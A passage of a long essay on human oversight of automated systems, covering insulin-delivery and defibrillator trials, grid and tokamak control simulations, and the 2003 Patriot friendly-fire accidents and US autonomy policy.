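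Two hours after breakfast, glucose was 30.9 mg/dL higher than before the meal when the meal had been announced, and 71.5 mg/dL higher when it had not. (The paper's abstract reverses this result, but the detailed results and the discussion both match the figures given here.) Over four hours, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83% of the time with announcements and 67% without, a difference of nearly 40 minutes per breakfast. By the end, glucose had returned almost to its starting level in both conditions.

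Meal announcements help mainly because the program can otherwise respond only once glucose has started to rise, and insulin given under the skin takes time to work. Announcements also had a small drawback, since glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.5% of the time with them and 0.4% without. A dose given before a meal cannot be taken back if it is too large.

The device's own rules also made a difference. After unannounced breakfasts, glucose rose by 56 mg/dL in Medtronic users and 87 mg/dL in Tandem users. Lo Presti and colleagues point out that the Tandem system gives only 60% of the correction it calculates, at most once an hour, while the Medtronic system can give corrections every five minutes. After announced meals, the two-hour rise did not differ significantly between the systems, so announcing a meal seems to matter more when the automatic corrections are more limited. But the comparison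 included only ten people on each system, the two groups used different sensors, and the systems were not assigned at random. The breakfasts were also small, and an unannounced pizza could be a much harder test. The study lasted only a month, too short to show the effect of skipping announcements for years.

### Exercise without a warning

Dovc, Macedoni and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-loop glucose control in young people with type 1 diabetes*, tested automated insulin delivery during exercise that was not announced to the system. Twenty children and adolescents cycled for 40 minutes on each of four hospital visits. A program controlled their insulin on two visits, and they used a pump without the program on the other two. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for a median of 84% of the time with the program and 69% without it. Dangerously low glucose was rare in both conditions.

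The comparison put the program at a disadvantage, because it had no warning of the exercise and the staff did. In the sessions without the program, the staff disconnected the pump during the cycling and reduced the background insulin by 20% for the next four hours. The program still did better than this fixed adjustment.

However, the trial had no condition in which the user told the program about the exercise, so it cannot show how much a warning would add to automation. The CRUMB study did show this for meals. There is reason to expect some benefit, because a program that detects exercise only from falling glucose cannot remove the insulin it has already delivered. A proper test would need a third condition, with the same program and a higher target set beforehand. It would also have to take place outside a hospital, because in daily life people forget to announce exercise, or announce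 it and then don't do it.

### A system that needs no announcements

Some systems require no announcements from the user. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, Boughton, Tripyla and colleagues (2021) tested one on 26 people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Each spent 20 days on the automated system and 20 on their usual insulin treatment, in random order. With automation, glucose was between about 100 and 180 mg/dL for 53% of the time, compared with 38% on usual treatment, a difference of more than three and a half hours a day. Time spent with low glucose also fell slightly.

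The program learned during the trial, and time in range rose from 36% on the first day to over 60% by the end of the 20 days. Of the 24 patients who answered a questionnaire, 22 said they spent less time managing their diabetes. This is a strong argument for removing the need for human input when people are already ill and tired.

Boughton and colleagues compared full automation with ordinary insulin treatment, not with a hybrid system, so their trial does not show that announcements are useless. Patients with type 2 diabetes also often make some insulin, unlike most patients with type 1. Together, the two trials suggest that automation is better than managing insulin by hand, at least for these patients, and that a reliable announcement improves automation further.

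People still made some of the decisions. The research team managed the devices, and each patient had a glucose target, typically about 130 mg/dL. That was higher than in an earlier hospital study of the same program, because these patients were frail. Patients with higher targets spent less time in range, and those with lower targets did not spend more time with low glucose. Boughton and colleagues conclude that the target need not be so high. As with defibrillators, a setting that seemed cautious may have done some harm. The evidence is weaker than for defibrillators, though, because nobody assigned the targets at random, and patients who were harder to treat may have received the higher ones.

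### What a user can still watch and change

Announcements are only part of an insulin user's control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. For monitoring to be useful, information must be available, noticeable and correctly understood. To intervene usefully, the person must also be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the time left.

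Gaube and colleagues apply this framework to automated insulin delivery. The user can see current glucose, arrows showing its trend and the amount of insulin still active, and can compare these with symptoms such as shaking or sweating. If something seems wrong, the user can check glucose with a finger prick, give an extra dose, temporarily change the target or turn the automation off. Clinicians review the records every few months and adjust the underlying settings, and manufacturers update the software. Gaube and colleagues call these slower activities *systemic* oversight, as opposed to *real-time* oversight by the user.

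The paper describes what people could do but does not test how well they do it. It lists several reasons they might fail: they may tire of alarms, trust the display over their own symptoms, or be asleep. A sleeping user is in much the same position as a defibrillator patient, who depends almost entirely on earlier settings and on the clinic.

Systemic oversight can work well even when people cannot intervene in real time. Fleeman and Aleong describe a trial in which clinics monitored some patients' defibrillators remotely and saw others only at routine six-monthly visits. Over 27 months, the rate of inappropriate shocks was 5% with remote monitoring and 10.4% without. Remote monitoring lets clinics spot a failing wire or a new bout of atrial fibrillation and deal with it before the device reacts.

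*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests asking the patient for confirmation through a phone app during an episode. This could make sense for a slower tachycardia, when the patient may be awake and feel fairly well. But an unconscious patient cannot answer, so the device would have to go ahead with treatment if it received no reply. The app would also have to allow for patients who are asleep or have left their phone in another room. No trial has tested the idea.

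### What randomisation settles

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the patients with high-rate settings did better because they were healthier to begin with. A randomized trial shows the average effect of one setting compared with another in the kind of patient who took part, but not how to treat other kinds of patients.

The insulin trials could be small because people eat every day. Twenty adolescents provided 240 breakfasts in a month, and each person served as their own comparison. A trial that counts deaths needs far more participants. With two equal groups, it needs about 65 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the death rate. If 5% of patients die during the trial, as in MADIT-RIT, that means about 1,300 patients. If a disaster struck only one installation in 10,000 during a trial, the trial would need 650,000 installations. Engineers who want to test alarm settings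 for power stations or missile defence systems have far fewer than that. They could count minor faults or false alarms instead, but a setting that reduces those might make the rare disaster more likely.

Military thresholds are also harder to test because an enemy can adapt to them. A heart cannot exploit a new cutoff, so a result from one group of patients is a fair guide to the next. But if a navy gave half its ships a higher threshold, an enemy who found out could target those ships, making the comparison unfair. Even a sound result might not hold once the enemy learned of it.

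## Simulation studies in power grids and fusion

Engineers can't run randomised trials of blackouts, but they can simulate them. A *look-ahead simulation* runs while a system is operating and forecasts what will happen next, so that a person or a program can choose what to do. It has to run faster than real time, or its forecast will arrive after the event. Engineers run a *rehearsal* beforehand to choose the settings of a controller that will later act alone. A rehearsal can take days, but it has to cover whatever might happen later, because nobody will be able to correct the controller in time.

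### Looking ahead in a power grid

Large blackouts often begin slowly. *Software and Hardware Decision Support System for Operators of Electrical Power Systems*, by Ruban, Suvorov and colleagues (2021), describes how a first fault, such as a short circuit, can overload parts of a grid while supply and demand stay balanced for ten minutes or more. If another failure then upsets the balance, equipment disconnects in a rapid cascade, and the grid can collapse within minutes. Operators can usually prevent a blackout only during the slow phase.

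Software from PNNL, a US government laboratory, takes a snapshot of the grid's current state and uses parallel computing to simulate how the grid would respond to a disturbance. *A Decision Support Tool for Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Pertl, Weckesser and colleagues, 2017), from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), shows how an operator might use such a simulation. The generators in a grid have to turn in step. A short circuit can make one of them speed up and fall out of step, which may set off a cascade. The *critical clearing time* is the longest that a short circuit can last before this happens. The tool aims for at least 200 milliseconds everywhere, since protective equipment should disconnect the fault within that time. It works in five steps:

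1. The program copies the current state of the grid into its model, including which switches are closed and how much each generator produces.
2. Quick rules about voltage and power flow pick out the junctions where a short circuit might be dangerous.
3. The program simulates a 200-millisecond short circuit at each of these junctions. Where a generator falls out of step, it works out the critical clearing time and ranks the junctions from worst to best.
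4. Starting with the worst, it lowers the output of the generator at risk until the critical clearing time reaches about 200 milliseconds. It also finds the cheapest way for other generators to make up the difference.
5. The operator sees the proposed changes and their cost, and either accepts them or adds a condition, for example that a certain generator is unavailable. The program then calculates a new proposal.

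In a test network with nine junctions, three had critical clearing times below the limit, the shortest being 149 milliseconds. The proposed changes brought all three up to the limit and raised generation costs by $1,131 an hour, or 2.3%. They also required another generator to produce more, which shortened the critical clearing times at two other junctions, though not below the limit.

In a network with 39 junctions, the quick rules left 13 to simulate, and four of these proved critical. Based on the run times Pertl and colleagues report, simulating the 13 and ranking the four would take about 21 seconds on a laptop. They cite 15 minutes as a reasonable limit for use in a control room.

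The operator has to decide whether protection against a fault that may never happen is worth $1,131 an hour. By the threshold formula, that depends on how likely the fault is and how much harm it would do. The tool shows the cost of acting but not the likelihood or the harm, so the operator has to judge those from experience.

### Testing an action before taking it

The system that Ruban and colleagues built for the Tomsk region of Siberia lets operators test their own ideas. Its simulator solves many of the grid's equations with analogue electronic circuits and can run five times faster than real time. It normally follows the live grid, but when an operator wants to try something, it stops taking live data and runs ahead. The operator can return to the starting point as often as necessary.

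One demonstration simulated an emergency on the regional grid. A line supplying oil and gas facilities had failed, and the remaining line was overloaded. Under the rules, the operator had at most 20 minutes, and the only way to prevent an accident was to connect the northern and southern parts of the grid, which normally run independently. Their voltages were 50 degrees out of phase, which is acceptable in theory. But when the user connected them in the simulator, the motors at the oil and gas facilities stalled.

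The user then went back, changed how the southern generators supported the voltage, and tried again. This time the connection worked, although the gap was slightly larger, at 54 degrees. A rule based on the angle alone would have been misleading, and discovering this on the real grid would have been harmful. Local dispatchers approved the formulas in the system, but the paper does not compare their decisions with and without the system.

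Some grid emergencies develop too fast for an operator to respond. Joseph, Cvetkovic and Palensky (2018), in *Predictive Mitigation of Short Term Voltage Instability*, studied one that can occur in summer, when a short circuit makes air conditioners stall. The stalled motors put a heavy extra load on the grid and keep the voltage low, which can bring down the grid across a whole area within seconds. Utilities usually respond by disconnecting customers in fixed steps, which may be too small to work or larger than necessary.

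The program compared ten step sizes for disconnecting load, from 2% to 20% of the load, with a step every half second while the voltage stayed too low. Steps of 5% failed to bring the voltage back to 80% of normal, and 12% was the smallest size that succeeded. Simulating five seconds took 0.45 seconds, plus a 2.95-second start-up that engineers could complete in advance. Ten runs in a row would take 4.5 seconds, but the first disconnection was due one second after the fault began, so the program would have to run the options in parallel.

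| System | Test network | Speed | Result | Did operators take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | 9 and 39 junctions | About 21 seconds to find and rank dangerous faults in the larger network | Critical clearing times of about 200 milliseconds or more everywhere | No |
| Tomsk | Small network and regional model | 5 times real time | A safe connection after a failed attempt | No trial reported |
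| Voltage collapse | Small network | About 11 times real time | Smallest sufficient disconnection found | No, fully automatic |

Automation seems the right choice for the voltage problem, since a person could hardly read ten forecasts in a second. People would still decide beforehand which options the program may consider and what voltage is acceptable. In the Tomsk and DTU systems, the operator has time to add information the program may lack, such as a generator's upcoming shutdown for repairs. These studies show that the calculations can be fast enough, but they do not measure whether operators use them well.

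### How much speed helps

Suppose a simulation runs ten times faster than real time and an operator has two minutes to act. Simulating one possible version of the next minute takes six seconds, so the simulator can produce 20 versions in the two minutes. Twenty copies running in parallel can produce 20 in six seconds, or 400 in two minutes. Nobody could compare 400 versions in that time, so a program would have to discard most of them. The operator would also need part of the two minutes to read the rest and act.

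Running the futures one after another also means that, if they all start from the same snapshot, the tenth is ready only as the minute it predicts ends. To compare actions that will take effect in two minutes, the simulator first has to compute those two minutes, which takes 12 seconds. That leaves time for 18 one-minute futures in sequence. With parallel copies, the whole comparison takes 18 seconds, so the operator can wait for newer measurements before starting it.

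A simulation that runs only slightly faster than real time is of little use. *Faster than Real-Time Simulation* (Liu, Ospina and colleagues, 2021), a survey, mentions a wildfire model that needs 58 seconds to simulate each minute of a fire. After an hour of computing, it would be only about two minutes ahead of the real fire. The survey also describes a simulation of the western North American grid that ran three times faster than real time.

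Faster simulation may also mean less detail. In tests by Joseph and colleagues, a simplified model of a 39-junction network took 1.38 seconds to simulate five seconds, not counting start-up. A more detailed model of the same network took 16.22 seconds, which is too slow to look ahead at all.

### Rehearsing a fusion discharge

In a tokamak, the plasma can escape within milliseconds, so people must decide what to do before the discharge. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained controllers in simulation and then used them on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. Tracey and colleagues later improved on these controllers.

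As in that later version, the engineers set targets for the plasma in advance and wrote a reward, which also penalised conditions the controller had to avoid. They then trained a neural network in 5,000 simulations at once, usually for one to three days, to prepare it for about a second of control. Unlike in GUIDE, no one rated its behaviour during training. The engineers loaded the trained network onto the machine without further adjustment. In each discharge, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset moment.

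In the first full test, the typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, within the 2 cm that the engineers considered reasonable. The typical error in the current was about 0.5%, and the target was 3%. Another controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only after a lot of design work.

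The algorithm had considerable freedom in how to meet the goals. When the engineers asked only for a steady position and current, it produced a rounder plasma, which is vertically stable. This was a good solution to the problem they had set, but they would have had to specify a tall plasma if they wanted one.

### Choosing how much risk to allow

A *tearing instability* breaks up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma and can end a discharge. Higher pressure produces more fusion power but tends to make tearing more likely. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to seek high pressure while keeping the predicted risk of tearing below a chosen threshold. The reward was

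R = β_N if T < k

R = k − T otherwise

where β_N is a standard measure of the plasma's pressure, T is the predicted risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is the threshold. Both β_N and T are predictions for 25 milliseconds after the controller acts.

Suppose the predicted pressure is 2.3 and the predicted risk is 0.6. The reward is 2.3 if the threshold k is 0.7, −0.1 if k is 0.5, and −0.4 if k is 0.2. Because the reward drops sharply when the risk passes the threshold, the controller gives priority to keeping the risk below it and raises the pressure only as far as that allows.

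The researchers tried three thresholds in one discharge each.

| Threshold, k | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | The risk stayed below 0.2 until 5 seconds, but a large instability struck at 5.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | The plasma lasted until the planned end, and its pressure recovered late in the discharge |
| 0.7 | The pressure rose faster at first, the risk then stayed around 0.7, and the plasma lasted until the planned end |

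Only the most cautious setting failed. The controller tried to reduce the heating before the instability, but the heating was already at its minimum. Engineers had set this minimum separately to keep the plasma well confined, and had not included it in the training. So the failure does not show that a low threshold is dangerous in itself. Seo and colleagues conclude that the best threshold lies somewhere in between. They may well be right, but a single discharge at each setting cannot show that 0.5 is better than 0.7.

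The risk is a short-term forecast that the controller updates throughout the discharge, and the controller usually acts before the forecast reaches the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 therefore does not mean accepting an even chance of losing the plasma. Changing k means training another controller, so on the day of an experiment engineers can choose only among the controllers they have already prepared.

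No one could have managed this risk by hand, because in an earlier discharge under conventional control the model could have predicted the instability only about 200 milliseconds ahead, roughly one human reaction time. Before the learned controllers took over, all but one of the session's discharges ended in a disruption. Afterwards only two did, one of them after an unrelated loss of control of the plasma current. The discharges were not run in random order, so other changes during the session may have helped.

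### More machines and longer plans

Researchers have since sped up rehearsal and extended it to other tokamaks. Tracey and colleagues made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation and cut the training time for a new task to a third or less. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports successful tests on DIII-D, including some in high-performance plasmas and during sudden losses of confinement. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a related neural controller that shaped plasmas precisely on TCV.

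In China, Xing and colleagues used a learned controller for the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges on the EXL-50U tokamak. In seven representative discharges, the typical error was 1–5 millimetres, about the same as with the conventional controller, and the learned controller placed less demand on the control coil.

In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) use rehearsal to help people plan the start of a discharge. This usually takes many rounds of trial and error, with engineers retuning the controller for each new plan. The researchers trained one controller to accept a range of targets for EAST, another Chinese tokamak. An engineer can enter a plan, such as a current of 300,000 amperes after 0.6 seconds, and see in a simulation whether the controller can carry it out.

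They tested 1,024 plans in simulation. The controller moved the plasma away from the wall and into the intended configuration in 86% of them, and kept it there until the end in 58%. Only 28% of the plans with the highest currents lasted to the end, compared with about 74% of the others. The researchers think that many of the failed plans may be impossible without extra heating. If so, the test helps engineers see which plans are achievable, but if the controller simply needed more training, engineers who relied on the test would reject plans that could work.

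The reward formula also determines which goal suffers when the controller cannot meet them all. Adishchev and colleagues based the reward mainly on whichever goal was furthest from its target, so that excellent control of the current could not make up for poor control of the shape. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) multiplies two scores, one for the plasma's stored energy and one for its *safety factor*, a measure of how the magnetic field twists. At high energy targets, the controller usually kept the energy close to its target but let the safety factor drift. The researchers attribute this to the scaling of the two scores, because a given percentage error in energy reduced the reward more than the same error in the safety factor.

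### When the simulation is wrong

These methods depend on the simulation behaving like the real system. Xing and colleagues checked theirs against two past discharges. In the first check, the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped, though the real plasma had stayed under control. The simulation matched that discharge only after the researchers multiplied its position signal by 2.3 and added realistic noise. The other discharge needed a factor of 2.6. Researchers can fit the factor to a past discharge, but they can't know the right one for a new discharge until it is over.

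One remedy is to have the controller add up its past errors, so that a small but persistent offset produces an increasingly strong correction. On a simulated discharge not used in training, this cut a time-weighted error score from 14.1 to 3.1. The conventional controller scored 6.7, so the learned controller was more accurate only with this change.

Choi and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak now under construction, using one model of how heat escapes. They then tested it without retraining on two other models, with different densities and heating. The typical error was 3.2% under the original model and 4.3% and 5.3% under the other two. The comparison is rough because the targets differed. A real plasma could also differ from all three models in the same way.

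The researchers also falsified the reading of the plasma's stored energy, making it 50 megajoules too low. The controller raised the energy until the reading was back near its target of 270 megajoules. The paper rightly takes this as evidence that the controller responds to measurements rather than repeating memorised commands. But the true energy must then have been about 318 megajoules, so a faulty sensor would lead the controller to hold the plasma in the wrong state while the display looked normal. Engineers would need an independent measurement to notice.

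### What the rehearsal leaves out

A simulation can be accurate and still omit something important, as the minimum heating at DIII-D shows. Pertl and colleagues deliberately left wind and solar power out of their test networks. The DTU tool simulates one severe kind of short circuit, so an operator who sees that every junction meets the limit knows only that the grid should survive faults of that kind. Simulating more standard faults would help only up to a point, because Ruban and colleagues cite research suggesting that most situations leading up to a grid emergency are unique.

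A controller can also adapt too closely to its simulator. Degrave and colleagues warn that networks with a memory could pick up peculiarities of the simulator that the real machine does not share. To make their controllers more adaptable, they varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between practice runs without giving the controllers the values, so the controllers had to find a method that worked for all of them. They also added the delays and noise of the real equipment, and stopped any run that reached conditions they knew the simulator represented poorly. These measures protect the controllers only within the ranges that the engineers thought to include.

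Testing a controller in a different simulator from the one used to train it can reveal over-tuning before it reaches a real machine. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to shut down a plasma safely, then tested it successfully in a more detailed simulator. They suggest using such controllers to produce a library of planned shutdowns, because engineers can check a fixed plan beforehand more easily than a network that might react in many ways. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes shutdown planning on a real tokamak, where researchers made their predictions before the discharge.

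Look-ahead simulations are easier to check in routine use, because operators can compare each forecast with what the grid did a minute later. But most days are uneventful, and a simulator that predicts calm conditions well may still fail in an emergency. Engineers could also test the simulator on recorded emergencies, though there are few of them and the grid may have changed since.

A controller may still fail after all these checks, so Degrave and colleagues advise having a simpler backup controller or an automatic safety cut-out on any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions. DIII-D went through several disruptions in a single session, but Seo and colleagues warn that even a few could damage ITER irreversibly. ITER's engineers will have fewer chances to learn from failures than engineers at smaller machines, so they will have to rely more on simulation. For new machines, Choi and colleagues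 suggest starting with discharges that leave plenty of room to adjust the heating and current, then moving towards the limits.

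## The record of air and missile defence

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with machines that can fire by themselves under conditions people set beforehand. Governments keep many of the details secret, but investigators have published accounts of some of the worst mistakes. Two of the best documented mistakes happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one.

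### Choosing a mode before the attack

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons, and Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, explains that all three can choose and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why they acted.

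Patriot has two modes (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). It fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode (operator in the loop), but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (operator on the loop). In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. Crews can also put the launchers on standby, which stops them from firing even in automatic mode.

People also decide beforehand which flight patterns count as a missile, which areas to defend and when a crew may fire in self-defence. In 2003, Patriot crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Once an attack begins, the crew's main power is to stop a shot. On Aegis, the software pairs targets with weapons within seconds and supervisors can override its choice, according to ARI's *Minutes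 to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. In an article for the US Army War College, White (2026) lists Aegis and Phalanx among the systems that predict where a fast threat will be and fire automatically.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years, considers the logic of its automatic mode unsuitable because engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any risk of error was acceptable there. Patriot works much lower, in air full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles came too fast for operators to handle each step. After the war, the Army was very confident in the automatic mode, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning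 against relying on it, but the warning had no effect.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

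The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The summary describes the crew as launching the missile but does not specify the operating mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic".

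The inquiry found that the criteria were far too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and an aircraft descending towards its base could meet the criteria. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on Iraqi threats or on recognising false alarms.

They also lacked information that might have corrected the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its encrypted challenge worked, but the Tornado's equipment for answering had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit may have given no warning. The planners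 of the Tornado's route home had not taken the Patriot batteries into account.

Nearly all of these problems existed before the Tornado appeared on the screen. People had time to think when they chose the criteria, rules, training and route, but they chose badly. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew.

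The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short wait would have improved the evidence, as it does for a defibrillator, but waiting is much harder for a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them.

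### An order to get ready

After this accident, Patriot units began putting their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system fired, and standby gave them one while keeping the system in automatic mode.

On 2 April, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile near the predicted point and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

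The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. In this account, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command post, which recorded it as one. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was being targeted. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command post ordered two launches.

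The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but both describe a human check that failed. In Hawley's account, the check depended on the director remembering the system's mode under pressure, because readying a launcher was routine preparation in semi-automatic mode but gave permission to fire in automatic mode. In Central Command's account, people treated two similar reports as strong confirmation, although two batteries with the same radar and software could easily make the same mistake.

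Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. American units engaged 11 targets, these nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so 82% of the targets were real missiles.

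Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,500 for each missile. A system that wrongly engaged one in 10,000 sorties would shoot down about four aircraft. Patriot wrongly engaged about one in 20,000. The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In signal detection terms, the base rate of missiles was much lower than the designers had in mind, so the threshold for engaging should have been higher.

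All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, while the Tornado's crew were killed under a separate rule for anti-radiation missiles. In the published total, that rule produced one false alarm and no hits. Tightening it would not have prevented any of the nine interceptions, so they do not justify it. The automatic mode for ballistic missiles is easier to defend, because an operator could not have managed each step of those engagements.

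The Board's public summary gives no count of how often crews stopped a mistaken engagement or correctly ignored a false track, so nobody outside the military can tell whether they prevent many accidents or almost none. The full report and the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified.

The Board also mentions a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. People can therefore make the same kind of mistake as the software.

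### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, first responded to the F/A-18 accident by withdrawing their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for units to request it. In Hawley's view, the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

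Later changes were more careful. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement and does not depend on anyone remembering what standby means. The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger command centre with a better view of the airspace.

Training proved harder to change. New exercises included cases like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. In a 2006 test of new software, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team showed that a course built on deliberate practice of difficult cases worked well.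 Units adopted the extra training equipment, but the Army largely ignored the teaching method.

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it detected. Developers assumed that operators would catch these errors but never tested whether they could, and the crews' training did not cover them. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

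### Five accidents compared

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogue 28 air-defence systems and compare the Patriot accidents with the destruction of three airliners.

| Aircraft | System | Killed | Time to decide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis | 290 | About 4 minutes | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | 2 | About 1 minute, or under 10 seconds | The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile |
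| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | 1 | Not published | The system or its crews reported a missile that was not there |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown | The launcher was probably working without the rest of its battery |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About 10 seconds | The crew expected cruise missiles |

The Iran Air case shows that a person can have minutes to decide and still decide wrongly. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending towards the ship. The captain also did not know that the system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and that the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A nearby frigate without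 Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain decided that the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

American commanders had lowered their threshold for firing the year before. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the captain had watched the jet and chosen not to engage. The United States responded by giving its captains in the Gulf much more freedom to fire. One case cannot show that the lower threshold caused the terrible false alarm that followed, but one would expect a lower threshold to make such errors more common.

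Iran's air defences were on their highest alert in January 2020, after Iran attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops. An Iranian commander said the network had warned crews several times that cruise missiles were coming. The operator who saw the Ukrainian airliner tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through. He had about ten seconds, and he fired. The warnings had in effect lowered the threshold for firing in advance, based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong, while airliners were still taking off from Tehran.

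Bode and Watts conclude that in some situations human control has become "meaningless". The task is too fast and too complicated for operators to deliberate, and each new automatic function leaves them less to decide. Militaries have accepted this reduced role as normal without openly agreeing to it. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around them and can question the system's decisions.

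The accidents support Bode and Watts's description of the operator's job. But they also argue that control at the moment of use matters more than control at earlier stages, and the Tornado case is evidence against this. The missile crew would have needed to notice an error that better criteria, chosen months earlier, would have prevented. The comparison also includes only failures, so it cannot show how often operators succeed. In the Malaysian case, it is uncertain how much of the engagement was automatic.

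Little is established about automation's role in more recent targeting errors. ARI cites press reports that American forces used AI to help choose targets in Iran in 2026, and that mistakes occurred, but does not trace any particular mistake to the software. Choosing targets also usually allows more time than missile defence does.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A person selects the specific targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive requires both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

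The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. ARI complains that an operator who has only glanced at a recommendation could satisfy its wording. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, finds that the directive sets strict conditions for developing these weapons, including senior approval and tests against enemies who adapt, but gives commanders little guidance on when and how to use them.

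### Setting the required confidence

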